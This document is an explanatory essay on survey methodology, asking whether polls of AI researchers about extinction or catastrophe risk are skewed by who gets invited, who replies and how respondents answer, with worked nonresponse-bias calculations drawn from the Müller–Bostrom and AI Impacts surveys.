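# Whether surveys of AI researchers overstate or understate concern about catastrophic risk

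## How a survey can misstate researchers' concern

Since the early 2010s, several research groups have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the future of their field. The questionnaires usually include a question about when machines will match human abilities, and some also include one about how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The answers attract attention because they appear to show what the people closest to the technology believe. However, most invited researchers do not reply, and critics and defenders of the surveys disagree about what those researchers think.

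In one large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that at least half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of something like human extinction. In another, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Only about 15% of the people successfully invited answered the first survey, and about 8% of those invited started the second. With so few taking part, readers can blame a poor sample for whichever result contradicts their view of how worried the field is.

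A survey can misstate researchers' concern because of whom the organisers invite, who chooses to reply, and how those people answer. Public criticism often does not separate these sources of error. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about the survey with the 5% median, includes complaints about all three. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that people with crowded inboxes would not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that the wording of the questions promotes the idea of an existential threat, which would distort the answers even if everyone replied.

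### Who counts as a researcher, and what counts as concern

The term "AI researchers" has no agreed definition. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted people who had written preprints in four computer science categories, a group that includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Neither survey specifically sampled safety specialists, who work to reduce the dangers of AI, or staff at the frontier companies that build the most capable models. In the preprint survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

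These groups may well hold different opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Familiarity may raise concern, or concerned people may read more about safety. Either way, inviting more safety specialists would raise the level of concern a survey finds, even if everyone invited responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much results can differ between populations when the wording stays the same. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The dates and settings also differed, so the gap isn't due to population alone.

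"Concern" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean how likely researchers think a catastrophe is or which risk worries them most. Suppose every researcher puts a 5% chance on extinction from AI at some point, and a 95% chance on serious damage to elections from AI-generated falsehoods within a few years. A survey of probabilities would find a median of 5% for extinction, while a survey of priorities would probably find that hardly anyone names extinction as their main worry. Both surveys could have perfect response rates and honest answers, and both would be correct. A researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely may also still name it as their main worry because the loss would be so great.

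*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts and 24 types of risk, provides some evidence that experts rank risks differently when choosing their top concerns than when rating severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns for the next five years, but twentieth when they rated severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures. The comparison is imperfect because each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, while everyone chose top concerns from the full list.

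Probability questions also differ in what respondents are told to assume. In one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that there will at some point be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then asked how likely its long-run effect is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In another question, they asked, without that assumption, for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build HLMI could consistently give a high answer to the first question and a low one to the second.

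### Nonresponse and bias

The response rate is the share of people successfully invited who answer at least one question, unless a survey defines it otherwise. Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person does not take the survey at all. Item nonresponse occurs when a person takes the survey but skips a question or leaves before reaching it. Item nonresponse is easier to check for bias, because people who skip one question have usually answered others that the organisers can examine. For people who never begin, the organisers have only information from elsewhere, such as an employer or a publication record.

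Nonresponse bias is the error in a result that arises because people who answer differ in opinion from people who do not. A low response rate does not establish it. Groves and Couper (2002), in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the relation for an average:

bias of the respondents' mean = nonresponse share × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The bias from nonresponse equals the share of people who didn't reply multiplied by the difference between the respondents' average and the nonrespondents' average, because the true mean is a weighted average of the two groups. In a hypothetical survey, 150 of 1,000 invited researchers reply and put the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average, while the other 850 would have said 8%. The bias is 0.85 × (12 − 8), or 3.4 percentage points, and the true mean is 8.6%. If 600 had replied, with the same two averages, the bias would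 have been 0.40 × 4, or 1.6 points. If the nonrespondents would also have said 12% on average, there would be no bias at any response rate.

The difference between respondents and nonrespondents can therefore matter more than the response rate. Groves and Couper give a worked example about spending on clothes, comparing a survey that 95% of people answered with one that 60% answered. Respondents spent an average of $201 in both. Nonrespondents spent an average of $501 in the first survey, which made its estimate $15.00 too low, and $228 in the second, which made its estimate only $10.80 too low.

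Evidence from real surveys is consistent with the arithmetic. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports that a compilation of 59 specialised studies found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also describes an experiment that compared the Pew Research Center's usual method, which had a 25% response rate, with a more rigorous survey that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

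The trait a survey measures can also affect who responds. The best example in the National Research Council review is American estimates of volunteering. Volunteers answer surveys more often than other people do, so surveys with lower response rates tend to contain too many of them. The difference persists within demographic groups, so adjusting the sample for age or sex does not remove it. Critics of the AI surveys suspect that worried researchers are likewise more likely to respond. A low response rate does not prove that a result is wrong, but at a rate of 15%, 85% of any difference between respondents and nonrespondents carries into the result.

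### The relative response rate

Much of the argument is about what share of researchers are worried, and it can be put in terms of one number, the relative response rate k. This is how many times as likely a worried researcher is to answer the survey as an unworried one. If unworried researchers answer with probability r, worried researchers answer with probability kr. Let p be the share of all invited researchers who are worried, by whatever definition of "worried" the analyst chooses.

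Out of N invited researchers, Npkr worried people and N(1 − p)r unworried people will answer, on average. The share of worried people among the respondents, q, is the first quantity divided by the sum of both. N and r appear in every term and cancel, which leaves

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives the formula in the more useful direction, from the published share back to the true one:

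p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

The overall response rate cancels out, so surveys with 15% and 60% participation give the same distorted share if k is the same in both. A higher response rate helps only to the extent that it brings k closer to 1.

In an invented field of 1,000 researchers, 250 are worried. A survey gets replies from 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others, so k is 3. The organisers receive 75 replies from each group and report that half the field is worried. Putting q = 0.5 and k = 3 into the formula gives the true share, 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 25%. The bias identity gives the matching overstatement of 25 points: 175 of the 850 nonrespondents are worried, or about 20.6%, and 0.85 × (50 − 20.6) is 25.

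Now suppose 400 of the 1,000 are worried, but only 10% of them answer, compared with 20% of the others, so k is 0.5. The survey gets replies from 40 worried people and 120 unworried people, which puts concern at 25%. The formula corrects this to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 40%, so the survey has understated concern.

The formula also applies to a median. If "worried" means giving a probability of at least 5%, the true median falls below 5% when p is less than one half, which happens when k is greater than q / (1 − q). With 60% of respondents at or above 5%, k would have to exceed 1.5. The formula cannot supply k, which has to be estimated from another source because nobody observes the opinions of people who did not answer. A k above 1 also does not show whether worried researchers were eager to answer or unworried ones stayed away.

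### The rival claims and what would support them

The most common criticism is that worried researchers are more likely to respond, which makes k greater than 1 and overstates concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey with the 5% median, accepts that safety specialists are probably more likely to take part and disputes only that there are enough of them to matter. The criticism would gain support if the estimates fell when analysts removed respondents with a strong prior interest in the subject, or if people who replied at once were more worried than people who replied after several reminders. *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* lists this comparison of early and late respondents among the common checks. The comparison assumes that people who needed reminders resemble people who never replied, which may not be true.

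Surveys can also overstate concern if people who find the question silly decline to answer it. Scientific American reports that Dietterich read the questions and declined, partly because some of them ask respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam also objected to vague speculation about extinction, but he had already taken part, and regretted it, so distaste for the questions does not always keep people out of the sample. Such distaste probably goes with a low estimate of the risk, but the two are not quite the same. Organisers have long worried about such abstention. The invitation that Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent to prominent researchers, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked for a reply "even (or especially)" from those who thought the exercise futile.

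If sceptics do abstain, there should be signs of it. Some would open the survey and quit at the first mention of extinction, or skip that question and answer the rest. Others would cite disbelief when asked why they declined. The most direct test is a follow-up survey of nonrespondents, which can sometimes be small. Groves and Couper calculate that in a survey with 60% participation, a sample of seven nonrespondents could be enough to detect the bias if nonrespondents differ greatly from respondents. With 95% participation and a small difference, the sample would need to be 20,408. The follow-up also needs a high response rate, which may be hard to get because people who refused once may refuse again.

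Mitchell's remark about crowded inboxes raises a separate claim, that senior researchers and people in industry are missing from the sample. She told Scientific American that she had ignored her own invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who ask her for more work, and she expected the sample to contain more junior people and more people keen to be heard. The absence of senior researchers would make the survey overstate concern if they are less worried than junior ones, understate it if they are more worried, and have no effect if the two groups think the same. Showing a bias in either direction therefore requires evidence that the missing group responded at a lower rate and that its opinions differ from those of the rest. Organisers can look up the employers and citation counts of nonrespondents, and they can compare opinions across groups among those who replied. They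 still have to assume that the senior people who answered hold the same views as those who did not, and the example of the volunteers shows how that assumption can fail.

The remaining claim is that people who do answer may show social desirability bias, which means reporting the view they expect others to approve of instead of the one they hold. This could make a survey understate or overstate concern. A researcher who fears seeming influenced by science fiction may write 1% while believing 10%. Another may guess that the organisers take extinction seriously and write a higher number than they believe in order to seem responsible. This bias doesn't affect k, and it would remain even if everyone responded.

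Good evidence that respondents shade their answers would come from an experiment that randomly assigns them to answer anonymously or under their own names, or to see or not see who is running the survey. A difference between the groups' answers would show whether the bias exists and in which direction. Informal evidence is much weaker. In a discussion of *existential risk from ai survey results* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk, one commenter suggested that public attribution had favoured lower estimates and that knowing who ran the survey had influenced the answers, but also listed noise as a possible cause.

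## The 2012–2013 Müller and Bostrom survey: skeptics who refused

Between late 2012 and mid-2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. The AGI group had attended conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. The EETN group belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The TOP100 group was the 100 most cited living AI authors.

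Each person received an email with a personal link, then reminders after 10 and 20 days. Müller and Bostrom had no individual addresses for members of the Greek association, so they wrote to its mailing list instead.

To encourage replies, they asked only four questions about AI and avoided familiar terms such as "singularity" that might put some people off. They defined HLMI as a machine able to match or beat an ordinary person in most jobs, a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which requires every task. One question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives these response rates and mean probabilities for the worst outcome:

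| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The invitation letter to the TOP100 group said that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but just 31% did.

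### Differences between the groups

The groups rank in the same order by response rate and by the probability they gave to catastrophe. People who had attended the AGI conferences ranked highest on both, and members of the Greek association ranked lowest.

Uneven response rates raise the combined probability of catastrophe, which is 18%. The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the answers, while the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and supplied 15%. Weighting each group's mean by the number invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers the combined figure to about 12%. The same adjustment lowers the 31% chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, which Müller and Bostrom give in their closing section, to about 25%. Neither adjusted figure is an estimate for the whole field, which does not consist of these four groups in these proportions.

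The adjustment also assumes that the people who answered resembled the rest of their own group. The pattern across groups gives some reason to doubt this, because if interest in advanced AI makes one group both more likely to answer and more worried than another, it may do the same among individuals within each group. But a pattern across groups need not hold within them. If the AGI participants answered more often only because they had just met the organisers, and this affected worried and unworried participants equally, the groups would still line up as they do in the table, but k would be 1 in each of them.

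Knowing Müller or Bostrom probably did make people more likely to respond. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the Oxford ones, where they announced the survey about ten days before sending it. They assumed that most people in the other two groups did not know them, and they say the response rates reflect this. An email to a mailing list is also easier to ignore than a personal one. Within the PT-AI group, a number of the nonrespondents came from a workshop on the web and philosophy, and they may have felt that the subject was outside their field.

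The difference in concern also has at least two possible explanations. People who already expect powerful AI may choose to work on it, or working on it may teach them something that other researchers miss. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to a book by Bostrom, offers the same two explanations for why AGI researchers predict relatively early dates for human-level AI.

A higher response rate leaves less room for error. If all 39 AGI participants who did not answer had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the group's mean would still have been 15.6%. The TOP100 figure is much less reliable because 71 of the 100 did not answer. The mean for the whole list would have been 2.3% if those 71 had all said zero, and 10.8% if their answers had averaged 12%.

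Even so, the TOP100 result was used in a public dispute. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni claimed that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad. They did not mention that only 29 people had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. Bostrom had been more careful in *Superintelligence* (2014), warning that small samples and selection biases ruled out any strong conclusion. He took the results mainly as a sign that the topic was worth a closer look.

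In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, the blogger Scott Alexander discounted the combined sample for a different reason, complaining that it contained too many people from "weird futurist conferences". He pointed out that the TOP100 answers looked much like those in a 2016 survey of researchers at major AI conferences. That similarity is only weak evidence that nonresponse didn't skew the results, since both samples could be missing the same kind of sceptic.

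### Dreyfus's refusal

One such sceptic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had published a book-length critique of AI in 1972. He belonged to the PT-AI group because he was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond human ability) was misguided and showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. Müller and Bostrom printed his reply with his permission and described it as characteristic.

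The invitation may have provoked some refusals. The TOP100 version said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A researcher who thought superintelligence a foolish idea could see from the title that the organisers took it seriously.

Dreyfus stayed out of the survey because he rejected its premise, so critics are right that a survey can lose sceptics this way. His case does not establish how often this happened. Müller and Bostrom do not report how many others replied similarly, and 379 of their invitations produced no completed questionnaire. A single refusal makes little difference to the results. If Dreyfus had taken part and put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the PT-AI mean would have fallen from 18% to 17.6%.

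Some people who shared Dreyfus's objections did answer. Their remarks appear on the PT-AI conference website, under *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. J. Mark Bishop cited Dreyfus and wrote that, given the definition of HLMI, he had to answer "never" when asked for its date and "zero" when asked about superintelligence. An anonymous respondent wrote that AI would get nowhere worthwhile until the field took Dreyfus's objections into account. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Sceptics may still have been less likely than others to respond.

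A sceptic may also make different choices about different surveys. Thomas Dietterich left a comment on this survey, which assumed that HLMI would arrive, but later declined the AI Impacts survey partly because it made the same assumption. He wrote in his comment that he could not see what incentive anyone would have to create HLMI with broad capabilities for action.

Alexander later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that both this survey and the 2016 one were vulnerable to this problem, because the least speculative people "might think the whole issue was stupid and not even return the survey". He gave no evidence that this had happened, and Dreyfus's reply is evidence about only one person.

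### The follow-up of nonrespondents

Müller and Bostrom had the same worry and tried to test it. They picked 11 nonrespondents at random from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to reveal any bias. One person from PT-AI and two from TOP100 answered. Müller and Bostrom left out the AGI group because they thought it was already biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek association because they could not tell which of its members had answered.

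Müller and Bostrom compared the late answers with the earlier ones on one question, the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. For the 50% chance, the late PT-AI respondent reportedly gave a year 9 years before the group's mean and 55 years after its median. (Given the published mean and median, those would be two different years, 2083 and 2103, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.) The two late TOP100 respondents gave an average year of 2025, which was 47 years before their group's mean and 25 years before its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, but they warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

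Three answers are too few to settle the matter. One date was later than the medians and two were earlier, the most even split possible. The dates also don't measure concern, because a researcher can expect HLMI soon and think it harmless. The questionnaire did ask about catastrophe, but Müller and Bostrom published no comparison of the late responses to that question. Alexander noted in Slate Star Codex that short timelines and high estimates of risk are only modestly correlated.

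A larger follow-up might have had the same problem, because 25 of the 28 people still did not answer. Suppose 14 of the 28 had refused on principle, as Dreyfus did, and the other 14 had been busy. Personal emails might persuade three of the busy people to answer and none of the others. The organisers would then receive three unremarkable answers, just as they would if nobody had refused on principle.

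Under the continuum of resistance model, reluctant respondents can stand in for nonrespondents. *Assessment of Non-Response Bias in Estimates of Alcohol Consumption* justifies this on the grounds that people who answer only after many attempts would have been nonrespondents if the organisers had stopped earlier. Late respondents sometimes differ from early ones. Among the veterans of the Gulf War era in *Assessing nonresponse bias in a 30-year study*, late respondents were more likely to smoke daily.

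But late respondents can resemble early ones even when the people who never answer are different. In *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age*, Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues (2021) compared people who answered a Norwegian health survey before any reminder with those who answered after one or two. The survey had a 41.5% response rate. On health and habits, the largest difference was 2.6 percentage points, yet an earlier study in the same county had found substantially more illness among nonrespondents. The slowest respondents were also closer in age and sex to the faster ones than to people who never answered. A researcher who thinks the questions make no sense is perhaps even less likely to resemble one who answers after a reminder, because a reminder doesn't change the questions.

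### How to score a principled refusal

Even if organisers knew who had refused on principle, they would still have to decide how to count those refusals. Suppose that 20 of the 71 missing TOP100 authors refused for Dreyfus's reasons. Counting each of them as a zero would lower the group's mean from 8% to 4.7%. Leaving them out is not neutral, because it gives the same 8% mean as if all 20 had answered 8%.

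Müller and Bostrom's question assumed that HLMI exists, so even someone who thinks AI research has failed, and who presumably sees little chance that AI will destroy humanity soon, could consistently give a high answer. Doubt about progress evidently does not guarantee a low answer. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as often critical of large claims for easy progress in AI, yet that group's mean for catastrophe was more than twice that of the TOP100 group. Scoring a skeptic near zero would be easier to defend for a question without the assumption, such as the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment.

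Treating a refusal as "no opinion" is more accurate for some people than for others. One respondent wrote of having "no interest or opinion" about the survey's questions. Bostrom also mentions researchers who were reluctant to give a number in interviews, some because they found the idea of "human level" AI ill-defined or misleading. Dreyfus, by contrast, had a firm opinion and had defended it for decades.

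His reply is best read as an objection to the question, and some of the comments PT-AI published are similar objections. Tom Ziemke wrote that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believe HLMI is possible, and asked whether forcing others to assume it would make their answers hard to interpret. Richard Sutton complained that the question about outcomes assumed a single "impact on humanity" and did not say what to compare it with. That complaint would apply equally to an answer of 1% or 50%, so scoring it as zero would attribute to Sutton a view he had not expressed.

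Organisers would do better to count objections separately and report them beside the mean. Readers could then work out the result under each assumption, such as the 4.7% and 8% in the example. Müller and Bostrom did something similar for the question about dates, which had a box marked "never", unlike the question about catastrophe. They reported how many people had ticked "never" and left those answers out of the averages. If Dreyfus had ticked "never" throughout, the average dates would not have changed.

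Counting objectors separately also requires them to explain why they are declining, as Dreyfus did and as some people who declined the 2024 AI Impacts survey did later. For the other 378 invitations that produced no questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom could not tell whether the recipient objected to the survey or was too busy to complete it.

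## The 2016 and 2019 surveys: missing senior and industry researchers

Müller and Bostrom pressed a few nonrespondents to reply. The team behind the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, instead compared nonrespondents' public records with those of respondents. A second team, with some of the same members, made a similar comparison in 2019. These comparisons help test the claim that senior and industry researchers are missing from the results.

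### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The median answer to the extremely-bad-outcome question was 5%.

The team recognised that researchers with strong views might be more likely to take part. To reduce this effect, they kept the survey to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality, offered payment and left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation. A researcher who shared Dreyfus's opinions would have found less to object to in this invitation than in one that named Bostrom's book.

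The team then collected demographic data on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 nonrespondents, using sources such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. The 406 may include people who gave only partial answers, which would explain why it exceeds 352. The two groups differed little in citation count, gender, country of origin or seniority, which the team measured as years since starting a PhD. Grace and colleagues concluded that they could rule out a large bias from these traits, but not a bias from traits they had not measured.

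The survey could not measure concern about AI among nonrespondents. Suppose 30% of researchers are worried, and worried researchers are twice as likely to answer at every level of seniority and in every country. Respondents and nonrespondents would then have similar citation counts and come from similar places, but 46% of respondents would be worried. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this survey did not lack senior researchers, but much weaker evidence that worried researchers were no more likely to answer.

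Among the survey's respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few presumably did both. The 21% figure alone does not show whether industry researchers were less likely to respond, and Grace and colleagues did not mention employment when they summarised how respondents differed from nonrespondents.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses (20%). They used a multiple regression to estimate how each trait was associated with responding, holding the other traits constant. Respondents had lower h-indexes than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in academia. (An h-index of 20 means that 20 of a researcher's papers have at least 20 citations each.) Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents. Zhang and colleagues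 saw no "concerning levels of response bias" overall.

The h-index result seems to conflict with the small differences in citations in 2016. However, the populations were three years apart, and the methods differed, with the 2016 team testing each trait separately. Another part of the 2019 study shows that the choice of method can matter. Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. When the team examined each trait separately, 14% of those who replied had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. In a multiple regression, no demographic trait had a statistically significant association with replying, though with only 84 replies, a regression could easily miss a real difference.

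These 352 people made a more direct test possible. The organisers already had 2016 answers from the 268 who did not reply in 2019, so in principle they could have checked whether people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe in 2016 were more likely to respond again. The check that Zhang and colleagues describe used demographic traits instead. Comparing earlier opinions would have had its own weakness, because everyone in the comparison had already agreed to take one such survey.

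The 20% response rate also overstates how many people answered the questions about the future. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions. A technical error that left questions out of some surveys may explain some of the missing answers, and the team tried to fix it by sending a corrected version in March 2020. About 12% of the roughly 3,000 people contacted (373) answered the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, including some who had taken part in 2016.

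### Why 5% and 2% are not directly comparable

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019. These figures are not a reliable measure of how concern changed, because the two surveys defined HLMI differently. The 2016 definition covered every task. In 2019, new participants read about machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A researcher could reasonably think that these less capable machines were less likely to cause extinction. The 2019 median also mixes the two definitions, since the people recontacted from 2016 saw the original one.

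AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2019 question as "similar but non-identical" and warns that much of the data from the two surveys is not directly comparable, partly because respondents had proved sensitive to wording. The 2019 survey, for example, asked for the same information about HLMI in two ways. People who named a year for each of three probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than people who gave a probability for each of three periods.

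When AI Impacts returned to the original definition in 2022, the median was 5% again. This suggests that wording explains at least part of the 2019 drop, but does not prove it, because the population and date had also changed. The response rates were nearly the same, at 21% and 20%, so they do not explain the drop. A change in who responded could have contributed, but neither survey measured the opinions of nonrespondents.

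### Whether senior and industry researchers answer less

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face is an example of the kind of researcher these samples may lack. She ignored her invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey because she avoids extra work for strangers, which has nothing to do with her opinion of extinction risk. A researcher who feared extinction might have ignored the invitation for the same reason.

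Mitchell expected the sample to have too few senior people and too many who were keen to be heard. People keen to be heard probably have stronger opinions than others, but those opinions could be that AI is dangerous or that the danger is nonsense. Mitchell also told Scientific American that the missing researchers might affect "the amount of wisdom captured" in the answers. This concern is about the quality of the respondents' judgment and does not imply that the reported probabilities are too high or too low.

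The 2023 survey supports her guess about seniority. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, using their best guesses from public data. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The overall response rate was 15%, so about 10% of these authors took part.

The largest gap found was for industry researchers, who were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If they made up 30% of nonrespondents, for example, they would have made up about 18% of respondents. In that case, about 10% of the industry researchers contacted would have answered, compared with 17% of everyone else.

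Highly cited researchers and industry researchers were therefore underrepresented in both the 2019 and 2023 surveys. The 2016 survey did not underrepresent highly cited researchers. None of these comparisons shows whether the missing researchers are more or less worried than the people who answered.

### Whether they are less worried

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts reports results on catastrophe for the sample as a whole, without dividing them by seniority or employer. The evidence comes from the following year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the share of each group that put at least a 5% probability on an extremely bad outcome:

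| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

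Seniority, measured by citations, makes little difference. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were slightly more likely than the whole sample to give 5% or more, and those with at least 10,000 were slightly less likely. Authors with at least 100 citations, a group that includes both of the others, were the most likely to give 5% or more, which suggests that those with fewer than 100 were, if anything, less worried. If so, having too many of the most junior authors would lower the result.

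By contrast, the share who answered 5% or more falls steadily with years in the field. It is below half among people with at least 20 years in their current field, so that group's median answer must be below 5%. This is the survey's best evidence that missing senior researchers could make the results overstate concern. However, years in a field are an imperfect measure of seniority, because a professor who recently changed fields would count as a newcomer.

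AI Impacts concluded that seniority had little effect on this answer. That conclusion fits the results by citations and PhD date, but it understates the difference of almost 10 points between the whole sample and the people with 20 years in their field.

Chance may explain some of these differences. AI Impacts does not list the number of people in each group, and some groups are probably small. Grace and colleagues' charts of predicted HLMI dates covered 229 people for citation count and 208 for time in the field. In a group of 50 people, a share near 58% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With groups of that size, the 1.2-point difference for researchers with 1,000 citations would be well within the margin of error, and even the 10-point difference for 20-year veterans could be partly noise.

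The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% among both industry researchers and academics. Both groups also had a median of 5% on the question about extinction. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, with a median of 12.75% compared with 10% among academics. "Industry" includes anyone who works for a company, so these medians may not hold for staff at the frontier companies.

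In 2016, neither citation count nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, and in 2023 neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect. Region mattered much more. Grace and colleagues found that 2016 respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Like the dates in Müller and Bostrom's follow-up, these results about timelines are only indirect evidence about concern.

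### Reweighting the 2023 result

Reweighting by the number invited, as with Müller and Bostrom's four groups, combines the difference in response rates with the difference in opinions. Let v be a group's share of the respondents and w its share of everyone invited. Let A be the result within the group and B the result among everyone else. The survey reports vA + (1 − v)B, and the reweighted result is wA + (1 − w)B. Subtracting the first from the second gives

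change in the result = (w − v) × (A − B)

The change is zero if the group answered at the same rate as everyone else (w = v) or has the same opinions (A = B). When both differences are small, their product is very small.

The published results do not include the share of invited authors with at least 1,000 citations, so this example assumes 20%. Out of every 1,000 people invited, 200 are highly cited. At the overall response rate of 15%, the survey receives 150 replies. The highly cited authors respond at 69% of that rate, so they send about 21 of those replies. They make up 20% of the people invited but only 13.8% of the respondents.

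Among the highly cited authors who responded, 59.0% gave at least a 5% probability of an extremely bad outcome. For the whole sample to come to 57.8%, the figure for the others must be about 57.6%. The formula gives

(20% − 13.8%) × (59.0 − 57.6) ≈ 0.09 percentage points

Reweighting by citations therefore raises the result from 57.8% to 57.9%. If highly cited authors made up 40% of the people invited instead of 20%, the result would be 58.0%. Highly cited authors are underrepresented, but correcting for this by reweighting raises measured concern only slightly.

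Time in the field is a harder test because the difference in opinion is larger. Suppose that 30% of the people invited had spent at least 10 years in their current field, and that they too answered at 69% of the average rate. Both numbers are assumptions, since the survey team did not report response rates by time in the field. The share of respondents who answered at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to 57.0%. For it to fall below half, which would bring the median below 5%, people with at least 20 years in their field would have to make up about four-fifths of everyone invited. That is implausible in such a young field, where the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

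Reweighting the industry and academic responses cannot move the median from 5%. In each group, at least half of respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less, so the same is true of any mixture of the two.

The share giving at least 5% could still change, because two groups with the same median can differ in that share. But the difference would have to be very large to matter. If industry researchers made up 30% of nonrespondents, as in the earlier example, they would be about 28% of everyone invited and 18% of respondents. Correcting for that 10-point gap would lower the result by 5 percentage points only if industry researchers were 50 points less likely than everyone else to give 5% or more.

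### Senior people who do not answer

Because about 90% of highly cited authors are missing, reweighting relies heavily on the few who answered. In the example, it uses the opinions of 21 people to represent those of the other 179.

Senior respondents may be less typical of their group than junior respondents are of theirs. A professor with little spare time gives up more to complete a survey than a student does, and the $50 that the 2023 survey offered probably mattered less to professors. The senior people who answer anyway may therefore have an unusually strong interest in the subject. If researchers with more interest also tend to be more worried, the relative response rate k would be higher among senior researchers than among junior ones. The similar results for the two groups could then hide a real difference in opinion.

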